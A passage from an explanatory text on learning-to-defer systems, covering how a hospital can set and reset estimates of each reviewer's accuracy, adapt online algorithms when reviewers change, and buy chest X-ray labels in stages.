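They also suggest that a reviewer could set the starting value by rating her own accuracy and her confidence in that rating. At their recommended strength, the rating counts for at most eight imagined cases. Someone who claims 95% accuracy with 90% confidence starts at an estimate of 85%. That reduction seems appropriate for an unchecked claim, but a hospital with records of its other reviewers can use them to set a better starting value.

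For a new reviewer, the hospital can use her own record or, if she has none, the population average. After a reviewer's long absence or poor test result, it could count each of her old labels as a quarter of a label, which moves her estimate back towards the average without discarding her record. Tailor and colleagues also recommend that the decisions in a context set be recent.

An online system needs a similar reset whenever a new reviewer logs in. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* can follow gradual drift, but by the ten-thousandth case each adjustment has shrunk to a hundredth of its original size. Adjustments that small would make an abrupt change of reviewer harder to follow, so the system should return to large ones.

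Gradual tailoring also lets the hospital buy labels in stages. The first 25 chest X-rays cost about $250 per doctor and are enough to detect a doctor who is right on 95% of some type of case when the machine is right on 86%. If a doctor's estimated accuracy is close to the machine's on every type, the hospital can stop buying labels and leave her on the population policy.
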